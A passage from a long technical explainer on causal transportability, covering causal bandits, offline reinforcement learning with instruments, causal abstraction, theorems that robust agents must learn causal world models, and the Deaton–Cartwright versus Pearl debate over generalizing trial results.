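It also assumes that confounding in the target and differences between the environments don't cancel out. In the loyalty club example, they do cancel out if the simulator works like model A and the real shop works like model B, where discounts do nothing. The simulated experiment and the real records then give the same purchase rates, so the equation holds without adjustment and the method would wrongly attribute a 20-point effect to the discount.

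Fitting a simulator to the target's own records can cause this kind of cancellation, because the simulated experiment may then match the records only by reproducing their confounding. Lelova and colleagues regard the cancellation as a rare accident, but that does not hold for simulators built this way. When such a simulator agrees with the records, the agreement is very weak evidence that an effect is real.

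### Agents that can also experiment in the target

An agent that can act in the real shop doesn't need an exact answer from the simulator. Computer scientists study this as a bandit problem, in which the agent chooses an action each round and receives a reward. It tries to keep its regret low, which is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action. In *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, the agent also has a selection diagram and data from one or more sources.

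Before its first round, the agent uses the source data to work out a lower and an upper limit on the average reward of each action. It discards any action whose upper limit is below the lower limit of another. It chooses among the rest with a standard optimistic rule, which scores each action by its average reward so far plus a margin, √(2 ln t / N), where t is the number of rounds so far and N is how often the agent has tried the action. The margin is large for actions that the agent has barely tried, so the agent keeps exploring them. The new step is to keep each score within the action's limits, so that an untried action can't score above the highest average reward it could have.

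For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that regret after T rounds is at most

8 Σ log(T)/Δ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ

where Δ is how much worse an action is than the best one. The left-hand sum, which grows with T, covers only those inferior actions whose upper limit is at least as high as the best action's true reward. Actions that the agent discarded at the start appear in neither sum. Better source data therefore lowers the bound by removing actions from it.

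The experiments used three small artificial tasks with 50,000 rounds each, repeated 1,000 times. In one task, the source data limited the four actions' rewards to the ranges 0.17–1, 0.30–0.79, 0.83–1 and 0.29–0.80. The agent could drop the second and fourth actions immediately, because neither could reach the third action's minimum of 0.83. Its average regret was 48, compared with 130 for an agent that had the causal graph but no source data. In another task, the agent couldn't rule out any action, but its regret still fell from 221 to 85, although results varied a lot between runs. In the last task, it fell from 174 to 96.

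These gains depend on a correct diagram. An unnecessary S-node only widens the limits and makes the agent explore more than necessary, but a missing S-node can make the limits wrong, as can a small or biased source dataset. Suppose the owner assumes that simulated and real customers respond to prices in the same way, and they don't. The agent may then discard the best price before serving any real customers, and real sales won't correct the mistake because the agent never offers that price.

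### Learning a policy from records alone

Sometimes the agent can't experiment anywhere and has to learn from records left by other people. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) study an agent that learns a policy from such records before it acts in the target.

Transfer is easy when the environments differ only in how often each situation arises, because the best action in each situation stays the same. In the snack shop, the best policy is to offer discounts only to bargain hunters, whatever their share of the customers. This policy carries over even though the average effect of a discount does not. It works only if the agent can tell the two types of customer apart and has seen enough of each.

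In the harder case the response itself differs, and the agent needs two sources. Say the reward depends on foot traffic outside the shop, which discounts don't affect. Customers of shop 1 respond to discounts at each level of traffic just as the target's customers do, but its street has a different amount of traffic. Shop 2 has the right traffic and the wrong customers. If the records left nothing out, the agent could average shop 1's response over shop 2's traffic:

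expected reward of action a in situation x = Σ_w E₁[Y | x, a, w] P₂(w | x)

Here w is the level of foot traffic. But the managers of shop 1 may have chosen discounts using unrecorded information. To address this, Liao and colleagues use instrumental variables, which shift a cause for reasons unrelated to the hidden factors and affect the outcome only through that cause. For example, a printer fault that kept discount labels off the shelves on random days would be an instrument for the discount. Foot traffic needs an instrument too, perhaps a bus diversion. The instruments must also be informative enough that only one response function fits the data.

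Because limited data leave some uncertainty about which model is right, the agent considers every model that fits the data reasonably well and picks the policy whose worst result across these models is best. If the smaller dataset has N records and the model has d parameters, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by an amount on the order of √(d/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling N roughly halves this gap. The guarantee holds only if the sources include enough of the situations and actions that would arise under the best policy in the target.

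Liao and colleagues tested the method in artificial environments where they knew the true effects. Its typical error fell from about 1.7 with 250 records per source to 0.085 with 16,000. Other methods stopped improving much earlier:

| Method | Error that remained with more data |
|---|---|
| Pool both sources, no causal adjustment | about 0.31 |
| Combine the sources, no instruments | about 0.30 |
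| Instruments, source 1 only | about 0.24 |
| Instruments, source 2 only | about 0.37 |

In a version with five decisions in a row, the method's shortfall dropped from 0.119 with 1,000 recorded sequences to 0.005 with 32,000, while that of simple pooling stayed near 0.44. The errors of the simpler methods grew as the sequences became longer, because each decision added to the bias.

Neither these experiments nor the bandit ones show how often real sources meet the conditions, because the researchers built environments that met them. The conditions for learning from records are especially demanding, because an owner would need two sources that go wrong in different places, valid instruments, and good reasons to believe they have both.

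### When a simulated action stands for a real one

Selection diagrams assume that the source and the target have the same variables, so that "set the price to $1.80" is the same action in both. The owner has to check this before placing any S-nodes. A simulator usually has far fewer variables than a real shop, and one simulated action may correspond to many real ones or to none.

The theory of causal abstraction deals with this problem. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues set out, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, the conditions under which a coarse causal model correctly describes a system that also has a more detailed model. Two maps connect the models. One, τ, translates detailed states into coarse ones, for example by adding up a week's receipts into a single sales figure. The other, ω, translates detailed actions into coarse ones. The coarse model is an "exact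 transformation" of the detailed one if, for every detailed action i that someone might take,

P(τ(detailed state) | do(i)) = P(coarse state | do(ω(i)))

In other words, taking the real action and then summarizing the result must give the same probabilities as translating the action into a coarse one and running the coarse model. Every coarse action must also have at least one detailed counterpart. And if one detailed action includes another, as "cut the price and put up a sign" includes "cut the price", its coarse counterpart must include the other's.

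Rubenstein and colleagues use the example of total cholesterol, which is mainly the sum of LDL and HDL. LDL raises the risk of heart disease, while researchers believed that HDL lowered it. A diet that raises total cholesterol by raising LDL would then have a different effect on heart disease from one that raises HDL. "Raise total cholesterol by 20 points" is therefore not a well-defined action, and no model with only total cholesterol and heart disease can predict its effect.

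"Price" can be ambiguous in the same way. In Iyer's invented store data, a 10% cut would raise sales by about 25% as a promotion but only about 5% as a new shelf price. If a simulator has one price variable and τ translates both actions into "price = $1.80", the simulated response will be wrong for at least one of them. The simulator's designer can add a variable for the type of price cut, or the owner can use the simulator only for promotions.

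The two simulators of browsing depend on a similar condition. In simulator B the agent sets browsing time directly. A real shop owner can only lengthen it indirectly, such as by offering discounts or slowing down the checkout, and customers stuck in a queue probably don't buy more. The combined formula holds only if browsing caused by a discount leads to purchases at the same rate as browsing that the agent sets directly.

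A simulator can be useful even if its customers respond differently from real ones, but only if some causal model that uses the simulator's variables is an exact transformation of the real shop. S-nodes can then mark where that model and the simulator differ. If no such model exists, as with the two kinds of price cut, an S-node at sales doesn't solve the problem, because the effect the owner wants to know isn't a single quantity.

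In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern argued in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the 2017 definition is too permissive, because a particular mix of outside factors can hide a real difference between two models. Suppose half of a shop's customers buy only with a discount, and the other half distrust discounts and buy only without one. Discounts then leave total sales unchanged, and a simulator in which discounts do nothing matches the shop exactly. If the first group grows to 70%, a discount raises purchases from 30% to 70% of customers, and no choice of customers can make the simulator reproduce this. Beckers and Halpern therefore require a match for every possible distribution of outside factors in the detailed model, though the coarse model's distribution may change with it. In their stricter definitions, the translation of states must also determine which actions are paired. A real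 action stands for "price = $1.80" only if the states it can lead to translate into all the simulated states with that price, and no others.

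## What an agent must have learned if it adapts to new environments

The results so far show what an agent can do with causal knowledge in a new environment. Another group of theorems shows what an agent must have learned if it already does well in many environments.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that chooses well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, whatever its design or training. Large neural networks adapt to a wide range of tasks without being given a causal graph, and they may rely on other regularities to do so, but those regularities alone are not enough to choose well under such a large set of changes.

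### From good choices to a causal model

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision, and receives a reward that depends on both the decision and the environment. For example, an agent in the snack shop might order either a large or a small delivery each morning. It earns one point if the order suits how busy the day turns out to be.

The environment then changes. Each change is an intervention that resets a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing it at one value or adding a constant to it. A change can also be a mixture of interventions, such as a 30% chance that someone closes the road outside. The agent knows which change has happened but can't practise in the changed environment. Its regret here is its expected loss on a single decision.

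If the agent has no regret under any mixture of these interventions, its choices are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its reward, including variables it never observes. If its regret is never more than δ, its choices identify an approximate model. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the graph may lack some weak causal links. The theorems hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters, such as ones that make a variable change the spread of rewards but not their average.

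The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent's best action switches. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, give a small numerical example, which fits the delivery decision well. Suppose a day is quiet 70% of the time when the road is closed and busy 90% of the time when it is open. A tester who doesn't know these figures can recover them from the agent's orders:

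- The tester tells the agent that the road will be closed, and the agent orders a small delivery.
- The tester then offers a mixture. With probability q the road closes, and otherwise a coach party guarantees a busy day. As the tester lowers q from 1, the agent switches to a large delivery at q = 5/7.
- At that point the two orders must be equally good. If p is the chance of a quiet day when the road is closed, a small order is right with probability qp and a large one with probability q(1 − p) + (1 − q). Setting these equal gives p = 1/(2q) = 0.7.
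- The tester repeats the procedure with the road open and a guaranteed quiet day as the alternative. The agent now switches at q = 5/9, so the chance of a busy day with the road open is 0.9.

The tester has learned, without seeing any record of trade, that closing the road raises the chance of a quiet day from 10% to 70%. However, the tester must know which variables exist and how the agent earns its reward. For more distant causes, the proof works backward from the direct causes of the reward to their causes.

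An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. If it switched at q = 0.75 in the first test, its regret would never exceed 0.05 points, and the tester would estimate p as 67% instead of 70%. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden variables. The recovered graphs and probabilities were less accurate for agents that were allowed more regret.

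They also prove the converse, that someone with a correct causal model that includes all common causes can compute the best policy for any known change and any reward that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error. So an approximate causal model is necessary and sufficient for low regret across these changes.

### When decisions change the environment

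The most important assumption in the 2024 theorems is that the agent's decision doesn't affect any part of the environment that matters for its reward. The assumption holds for the delivery, because ordering more snacks doesn't make the day busier, but not for a discount, which works by changing what customers do. The theorems also assume that the best decision depends on the environment. If a small delivery were always best, an agent could order one every day without knowing anything about roads or customers.

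*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment. In one example, an AI system controls a sprinkler. It is rewarded for wet grass and penalized for using water, and it is given the month, which affects the chance of rain.

In the workshop version of the proof, the tester must already know the direct effects of the decision, such as how the sprinkler and rain together wet the grass. The tester can then infer the rest of the model, such as how the month affects rain, from the agent's choices. In the discount example, the tester could use this method to learn what an agent knows about busy weeks or the mix of customers, but would already need to know how a discount affects purchases, which is what the shop's owner most wants to learn.

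### Many goals in one environment

An agent may also be versatile by pursuing many goals in one unchanging environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this also requires a model. The agent in the paper sees the full state of the environment and receives goals with several steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

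The tester again asks the agent to choose between alternatives. Suppose the tester wants to know the agent's estimate of how likely a discount is to empty the shelf in a quiet week. The tester could offer two ways to succeed: put up a red sign and then have at most 30 of the next 100 quiet-week discounts empty the shelf, or put up a blue sign and then have more than 30 do so. An agent that puts the chance at 50% should choose blue. By changing the number 30, the tester can find where the agent switches signs and so estimate the probability.

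If P is the true probability of an outcome after an action, and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in a goal, and δ is a failure rate, meaning that the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 with 101 steps and 0.022 with 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. With 1,001 steps, its error is at most 0.065. The error can still be large relative to the probability of a rare event. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model.

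Unlike the 2024 theorem, this one covers actions that change the environment. But the recovered model describes only what actions do in one fixed environment, not how their effects would differ in another.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. Oddly, as Cifuentes points out, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the tester states the goals in terms of the hidden states. The agent can then achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the tester could state goals only in terms of what the agent observes, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. The proof also assumes that agents have unlimited time, so they can reach any state by wandering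 at random.

### Telling environments apart

In the 2024 theorems, the agent knows which change has happened, but an agent that moves from a simulated shop to a real one may not be told. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must work out from experience which environment they are in, in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* They prove that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents in each at that point.

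They tested this in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork, with the goal at the end of one arm. The "up" and "down" controls work normally in one version and are swapped in the other. An agent without memory reached the goal in 19% of episodes, compared with 50% expected from picking an arm at random. It often failed to settle on an arm before time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes, and an agent without memory succeeded every time when given a label for the version. An agent with both memory and the label reached only 78%, so the memory agents' failures were probably due in part to difficulties in training.

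The first time an agent reached the fork, its internal state contained no information about the controls. After agents with memory had entered an arm and come back, a simple classifier could identify the version from their internal state 97% to 100% of the time. The same applies to the two shops from the loyalty-club example, whose records are identical although discounts work in only one. An agent can't do well in both until it has offered a discount to someone who wouldn't normally get one.

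### What success in one sandbox shows

These theorems assume low regret across a large set of changes or goals, so they don't show that every capable agent understands the world. A high score in one sandbox is much weaker evidence of understanding. An agent could do well in *Vending-Bench* by following a few fixed rules about stock and prices. Its score wouldn't show whether it knew why those rules worked, or what to do if customers started responding to prices differently.

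But if the designers varied everything in the simulator and the agent adapted each time, the theorems would imply that the agent had an approximate model of the simulator. In *Vending-Bench*, that model would include GPT-4o's guesses about prices, whether or not they were right. To use the model in a real shop, the agent would still need the information that S-nodes and target data supply in the theory of transport.

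The theorems also don't imply that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. The loyalty-club shop's records don't determine whether discounts work, so no training method can use those records alone to produce an agent that chooses well whether they do or not, however large its neural network is.

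The theorems show that an agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that someone who could ask it enough questions could calculate the model from its choices. They don't show that the agent stores a causal graph, reasons with one or could explain it.

### Predicting from causes alone

The theorems require an agent to succeed under every change in a very large set, but a deployed agent may face only a few moderate changes. Whether causal knowledge helps much in those conditions is an empirical question, and the results of the best-known test were discouraging.

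If causal relationships are more stable than other associations, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should hold up better in a new environment. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, using statistical models that predict an outcome from a table of features. For each of 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they selected the features that influence the outcome, trained models in one environment and tested them in another.

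In all 16 tasks, Nastl and Hardt found that models that used all available features were more accurate than models that used only causal ones, in both the original environment and the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between the two environments. Special methods for learning causal relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features. The results held when the researchers allowed for mistakes in deciding which features were causal.

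A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), argues that this was not a fair test of the theory. Several of the causal features had a different relationship with the outcome in the new environment, so the stability the theory assumes was missing. Some features that weren't causes did have a stable relationship with the outcome, and models without them were at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it is little help in choosing a model, because someone can know which features are causes without knowing which relationships are stable.

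Nastl and Hardt's findings don't contradict Richens and Everitt, because using only causes to make predictions is different from having a causal model. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To judge the patients' risks, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A doctor who ignored symptoms because they are effects of a disease would make worse diagnoses. With a causal model, the doctor can tell when to trust a symptom, for example by taking into account that the treatment suppresses it. Nastl and Hardt also tested predictions rather than actions, and a symptom can predict illness very well even if removing it wouldn't cure anyone.

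The size of the change also matters. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner with plenty of source data and a few labelled cases from the target. In its skin cancer example, two populations differ in skin tone, which alters how one symptom relates to the disease, and nobody knows whether a second symptom is affected too. A model that uses only causes is safe either way, but one that includes the second symptom will predict better if that symptom is unaffected.

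The learner can use the target cases to choose between such models. Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear models, that if the models' average squared errors in the target differ by Δ, the learner needs on the order of 1/Δ target cases, or roughly 100 for a difference of 0.01. With fewer cases, no method can reliably benefit from the causal knowledge. Causal knowledge saves the most data when the models differ greatly, as they tend to after large changes in the environment. After small changes, a model trained on everything may do just as well, which fits what Nastl and Hardt found.

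### Causal models for language-model agents

Causal knowledge is more useful to agents than to predictors because agents choose actions. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027; released October 2026) studies language-model agents that work with several connected systems, such as payment and shipping. A world model trained on past activity may learn that a shipment usually follows a payment update. If a hidden factor causes both, the agent will wrongly expect a shipment when it changes the payment record itself.

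Song and Cai increased the strength of a hidden common cause from 0 to 1 in artificial data. The squared error of a model trained on sequences of events rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04.

For real agents, they built a system that records what happens after each action, keeps the links that recur, and uses them to check an action before the agent takes it. They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

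| Tasks completed | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Model of past sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal graph | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Song and Cai's full system | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

Giving agents the true causal graph barely improved their success on the household tasks. In another τ-bench test, highlighting the current goal raised the success of agents with the true graph from 45% to 75%. These results are consistent with the converse theorem, which shows that someone with a correct model could calculate a good policy. A language model with a causal graph in its prompt may not do the calculation, and the graph alone doesn't include the necessary probabilities.

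Song and Cai describe most of these comparisons as diagnostic tests rather than precise rankings. On the household tasks, a baseline with hand-written task structure reached 45.5%, and with only 134 tasks, chance could explain the gap between the baseline and the full system. Each comparison also used a single benchmark, so the results show that causal information can help an agent plan, but not that it helps the agent move to an environment with different mechanisms.

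### Learning from random actions

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) tested models in changed environments. The models learned from recordings of expert agents that coordinate with each other, for example by letting one another pass in a narrow corridor. Experts act for reasons that a recording doesn't show, which creates confounding. If cars in neighbouring lanes always set off together when the light turns green, a model may treat one car's movement as the cause of the other's.

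Ghosh made the experts choose some of their moves at random, varying the share from 1% to 99%. This randomization serves the same purpose as the coin flip in the shop manager's pricing. As the share of random moves rose, the causal graphs recovered from the recordings became more accurate. The models' predictions for agents that behaved very differently from the experts also improved, with errors falling by up to a factor of 100 in one task.

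Models with better causal graphs also predicted better, but Ghosh found that the graphs weren't the reason. Across 1,240 trained models, the link disappeared once Ghosh compared models trained with the same amount of randomness. A neural network with no graph did as well on the same data, and a deliberately corrupted graph was worse than none. These results fit the 2024 theorems, under which an agent's choices must contain the information in a causal model, but nobody has to give the agent a graph. A graph did help in some harder cases. In a stretched version of one task that agents could only partly observe, a model with a graph had about half the error of one without.

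Random actions stopped helping when Ghosh rearranged the layout. With 1% random actions, a model's typical error in a rearranged layout was 1.9 times its error in the training layout, and with 99% it was 5.3 times. Some of this increase could come from lower errors in the training layout, which Ghosh divides by. When Ghosh changed a rule of movement but kept the layout, errors stayed about the same at every level of randomness. Random actions had given the models more varied experience of the original layout but none of any other. Ghosh notes that users can't tell from the model alone which kind of change a new environment will bring.

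## The dispute over carrying trial results to new places

Like Ghosh's random actions, a randomized controlled trial can reveal a lot about one setting but little about others. Researchers choose at random which participants get a medicine or join a social program. A government that reads about a successful trial abroad wants to know whether the program would work at home. Economists and philosophers have long argued about this problem. Most accept that the trial alone isn't enough to tell, but they disagree about what else the government needs to know, who can supply it, and how much the trial contributes to the answer.

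### What a trial shows

*Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), a long critique by Angus Deaton, an economist at Princeton University, and Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher at Durham University, drew replies from across medicine and the social sciences. Deaton and Cartwright object to ranking trials above all other methods regardless of the question, though they don't oppose trials themselves. A trial estimates the average difference that a treatment makes to the people who take part, called the average treatment effect. These are often just the people who were available and willing, so researchers need a further argument before they apply the average to anyone else. In *The limitations of randomised controlled trials* (2016), Deaton and Cartwright mention an early finding that people who volunteer for job training tend to have had a recent drop in wages. Training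 might do more or less for people whose wages have been steady.

Assigning treatment by lottery doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, even for the people in the trial. It makes the estimate right on average over many imaginary repetitions, but researchers usually run a trial once, and chance may put more of the healthier people in one group. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, compare this to an archer who is unbiased but never hits the target, because half the shots miss by two feet to the left and half by two feet to the right. Larger samples usually help, but they help less when one or two people account for much of the total, as can happen with health spending.

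They are blunter about new places, writing that success in one situation is "exceedingly weak evidence" that a treatment will work in the same way elsewhere. They borrow Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that learns, over many mornings, that the farmer's arrival means food, until on Christmas morning the farmer wrings its neck. A randomized trial would have led the chicken to the same conclusion, because the chicken didn't know why the farmer was feeding it and couldn't have learned this from more mornings of the same kind.

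Deaton and Cartwright nevertheless think it is a mistake to demand external validity from trials, in the sense that the same result should hold elsewhere. Few trials can meet this demand, and a trial that fails it can still be useful. It may refute a general theory, prove that a treatment can work somewhere, or show donors whether their money achieved its aim. Its result can also be one input to a calculation that gives a very different answer. Suppose fertilizer raises a cocoa farmer's crop, and therefore income, by 10% in a small trial. If every farmer used it and the extra cocoa pushed the price down by 20%, incomes would fall by 12%. The income gain doesn't hold at that scale, but an economist who knows how the price responds still needs the trial result to calculate what would happen to incomes.

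The economist Kenneth Arrow did something similar for the RAND health experiment, which tested whether people use more medical care when their insurance is more generous. The experiment made care cheaper for a limited time, while policymakers wanted to know the effect of a lasting change. People might rush to get treatment while it is cheap. Arrow divided time into two periods and considered three responses:

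- s₁₁, the change in care now when care is cheaper now, which the experiment measures
- s₂₁, the change in care later when care is cheaper now, which researchers can measure by following the participants after the experiment
- s₁₂, the change in care now when care will be cheaper later, which the experiment can't measure

The response to a lasting price cut is s₁₁ + s₁₂. Standard consumer theory implies that s₁₂ = s₂₁ once the analyst has removed the effect of the price change on people's real incomes, so the response equals s₁₁ + s₂₁. If temporarily cheap care led to 10 extra visits per 100 people during the experiment and 4 fewer afterwards, a lasting cut would lead to 6 extra visits per 100 people in the first period. Deaton and Cartwright report that the short-run and long-run responses in the actual experiment seem to have been fairly similar, though nobody could have known that from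 the trial's average effect alone.

### Support factors

Cartwright expects results to vary because a cause rarely works by itself. A television left on can burn down a house, but only under other conditions, such as faulty wiring and flammable material nearby. Deaton and Cartwright call these conditions support factors. They take the idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who held that what people call a cause is usually one part of a combination that is enough to produce the effect. The combination wouldn't be enough without that part, but other combinations could also produce the effect.

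They write this as an equation for each person i:

Y_i = θ(w_i) T_i + Σ_j γ_j x_ij

Y is the outcome, and T is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for everyone else. The x's are other causes, which add to the outcome whether or not the person gets the treatment. The support factors are in w, and θ(w) is the treatment's effect on someone with those factors. A trial estimates the average of θ(w) among its participants. That average effect holds in another population only if θ(w) has the same average there.

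Worm infection is an obvious support factor for deworming drugs. The Poverty Action Lab, a research centre that runs trials around the world, once ranked education programs by the extra schooling they bought for $100. Deworming in Kenya ranked far ahead of the others, at 11.91 years. Cartwright (2012) points out in *Will This Policy Work for You?* that the Kenyan study took place in Busia, an area near Lake Victoria with some of the highest infection rates in the country. If the drug helps only infected children, and helps each of them equally, the benefit per child treated would be a quarter as large in a place with a quarter of Busia's infection rate. The centre says on its website that the study contributed to deworming programs in 26 countries.

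With infection, a planner knows what to measure, but Cartwright's main example shows how a planner can miss a support factor that seems obvious afterwards. A nutrition project in rural districts of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, home to about nine million people, combined health measures, extra food for children and lessons for mothers about feeding them. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this project and other nutrition programs in the same areas. Bangladesh then modeled a project on it. After six years, according to Save the Children UK, malnutrition was as common in the project areas as outside them, even though carers in the project areas knew more about nutrition.

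The planners knew that lessons are useless without food, so the project supplied food too. But families in Bangladesh often gave the child this food instead of the usual meal, which someone else then ate. Mothers there also had less control over what their children ate. Men did the shopping in rural areas, and where a wife lived with her mother-in-law, the mother-in-law ran the women's side of the household.

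Cartwright thinks the two places probably shared a causal principle, but not the one the planners had in mind. Their principle, that teaching mothers and supplying food improves children's nutrition, was true in Tamil Nadu but false in Bangladesh. A better candidate is that children eat better when extra food reaches them and the person who controls the household's food knows about nutrition and puts the children first. That person was the mother in Tamil Nadu but often wasn't in Bangladesh, so teaching mothers there was in effect a different action, much as a promotion differs from a lasting price cut.

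Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, recommend two kinds of search before anyone copies a program. In a horizontal search, planners list the support factors the program needs. In a vertical search, they describe what was done in more general terms, such as "give the food and the lessons to whoever runs the household", and ask who fits that description in the new place. Hardie and Cartwright also suggest imagining that the program has failed and asking what went wrong.

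Their short version of the Bangladesh story attributes the failure almost entirely to mothers-in-law. In her longer account, Cartwright says that only a sizeable minority of women lived with theirs, so this can't explain a complete lack of improvement, and the substituted meals probably mattered more. Both explanations also came after the failure. They are plausible and fit what people knew about the region, but they don't show that a planner following this advice in advance would have picked the right factors from the many that might have mattered.

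### Pearl's reply, and what a graph can capture

Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, welcomed Deaton and Cartwright's attack on the special status of trials, but complained that they called for combining trials with other knowledge without giving any rules for doing so. The theory of transport that he developed with Bareinboim has such rules.

Deaton and Cartwright had already objected to this theory. They argued that the great advantage of a trial is that researchers don't need to know the causal structure behind the outcome, but that they lose this advantage when they carry the result elsewhere with a selection diagram, which requires that knowledge. Pearl answers that the two tasks require different knowledge. Researchers may not know why patients choose a treatment, which is the problem that random assignment solves. But they may know a lot about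 how their participants differ from other people, because they recruited the participants themselves.

Deaton and Cartwright reply that researchers who list the differences between two places also have to know that everything else relevant is the same. Planners who drew a selection diagram for Bangladesh could have marked that families there were poorer or had less schooling. Unless they also put an S-node at children's nutrition, they would have assumed that a given amount of food and teaching has the same effect on similar families in both places.

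A graph can still represent a missing support factor. "Who controls the food" can be a variable in the diagram, like customer type in the snack shop. If planners know how common each arrangement is in Bangladesh, they can reweight the results from Tamil Nadu, provided that Tamil Nadu has enough families of each kind. If mothers control the food in nearly every family there, the Indian data contain almost no information about other families, just as the simulated shop contained none about tourists. If nobody has thought of the variable, an S-node added at nutrition as a precaution will correctly block the inference.

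But the graph can include a factor like the mother-in-law only after someone has identified it. Deaton and Cartwright concede that researchers can always add a yes-or-no variable for "has the right social structure", but say that naming a structure doesn't reveal which of its details matter. Howard White, who described the mother-in-law problem, credited anthropological writing with its discovery. The two sides disagree about which part of the work is hard. Pearl regards the problem of carrying results to new places as "solved" mathematically, because he and Bareinboim proved exactly which assumptions are sufficient and necessary. Deaton and Cartwright think the hard part is finding good evidence that the assumptions are true of two actual places.

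They also have a more technical reservation, which is that the graphs Pearl and Bareinboim use have no loops, while economists often study variables that determine each other, such as supply, demand and price. The cocoa example depends on such a relationship.

### Which measure of an effect stays the same

Pearl also wrote that nobody can drop an assumption his theory requires without adding another one elsewhere. An exchange between epidemiologists and Pearl's group shows how much replacing one assumption with another can matter.

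Suppose a trial finds that a drug raises the risk of a side effect from 10% to 28%. In another country, 40% of people have the same symptom without the drug, for reasons that nobody has measured. What will the risk be with the drug? The answer depends on which measure of the effect a doctor expects to stay the same:

| Measure assumed to be the same | Value in the trial | Predicted risk with the drug |
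|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 18 points | 58% |
| Risk ratio, 28% ÷ 10% | 2.8 | 112% |
| Odds ratio, (28 ÷ 72) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) | 3.5 | 70% |
| Survival ratio, 72% ÷ 90% | 0.8 | 52% |

The survival ratio compares the shares of people who escape the side effect. One prediction in the table is impossible, but the trial can't show which, if any, of the others is right.

Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, connect the choice to biology. They define two probabilities:

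- G is the chance that someone who would have the outcome without treatment still has it with treatment.
- H is the chance that someone who would escape the outcome without treatment still escapes it with treatment.

Suppose the drug causes the side effect in people with a certain gene variant and never prevents it in anyone, so G is 1. If one in five people carries the variant in both countries, and carriers are as likely as others to have the symptom without the drug, H is 0.8 in both. H then equals the survival ratio, so the correct prediction is 52%. For a treatment that only prevents an outcome, the same reasoning supports using the risk ratio. Huitfeldt and colleagues note that this fits the handbook of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. According to the handbook, when treatments aim to prevent a bad outcome, the risk ratio for that outcome varies less between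 studies than the ratio for avoiding it.

In the ordinary selection diagram for this case, the outcome needs an S-node because unmeasured causes make the symptom more common in the second country. With that S-node, the diagram gives no way to use the trial's results to estimate the effect there. Huitfeldt and colleagues concluded that such diagrams may be of little help in thinking about why effects vary.

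Carlos Cinelli, a statistician, and Pearl replied in a note that became *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*. They argue that the result depends on restricting the form of the outcome's equation, and that it follows from the structural model once the analyst writes the restriction down. In the drug example, the restricted equation is

Y = B or (X and C)

B stands for all the other causes of the symptom, X for taking the drug and C for carrying the gene variant. The S-node now points at B alone. Someone who takes the drug escapes the symptom only if both B and C are absent. If B and C are independent in both countries, then

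P*(Y = 0 | do(X = 1)) = P*(B = 0) × P(C = 0) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

The trial gives P(C = 0) = 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.80, and data on untreated people in the second country give P*(B = 0). The predicted risk is again 52%.

The two groups therefore agree about the arithmetic. Huitfeldt and colleagues are right that a diagram with an unrestricted S-node at the outcome would discard usable knowledge. But as Cinelli and Pearl point out, that knowledge fits easily into a structural model, where anyone can see what the prediction depends on.

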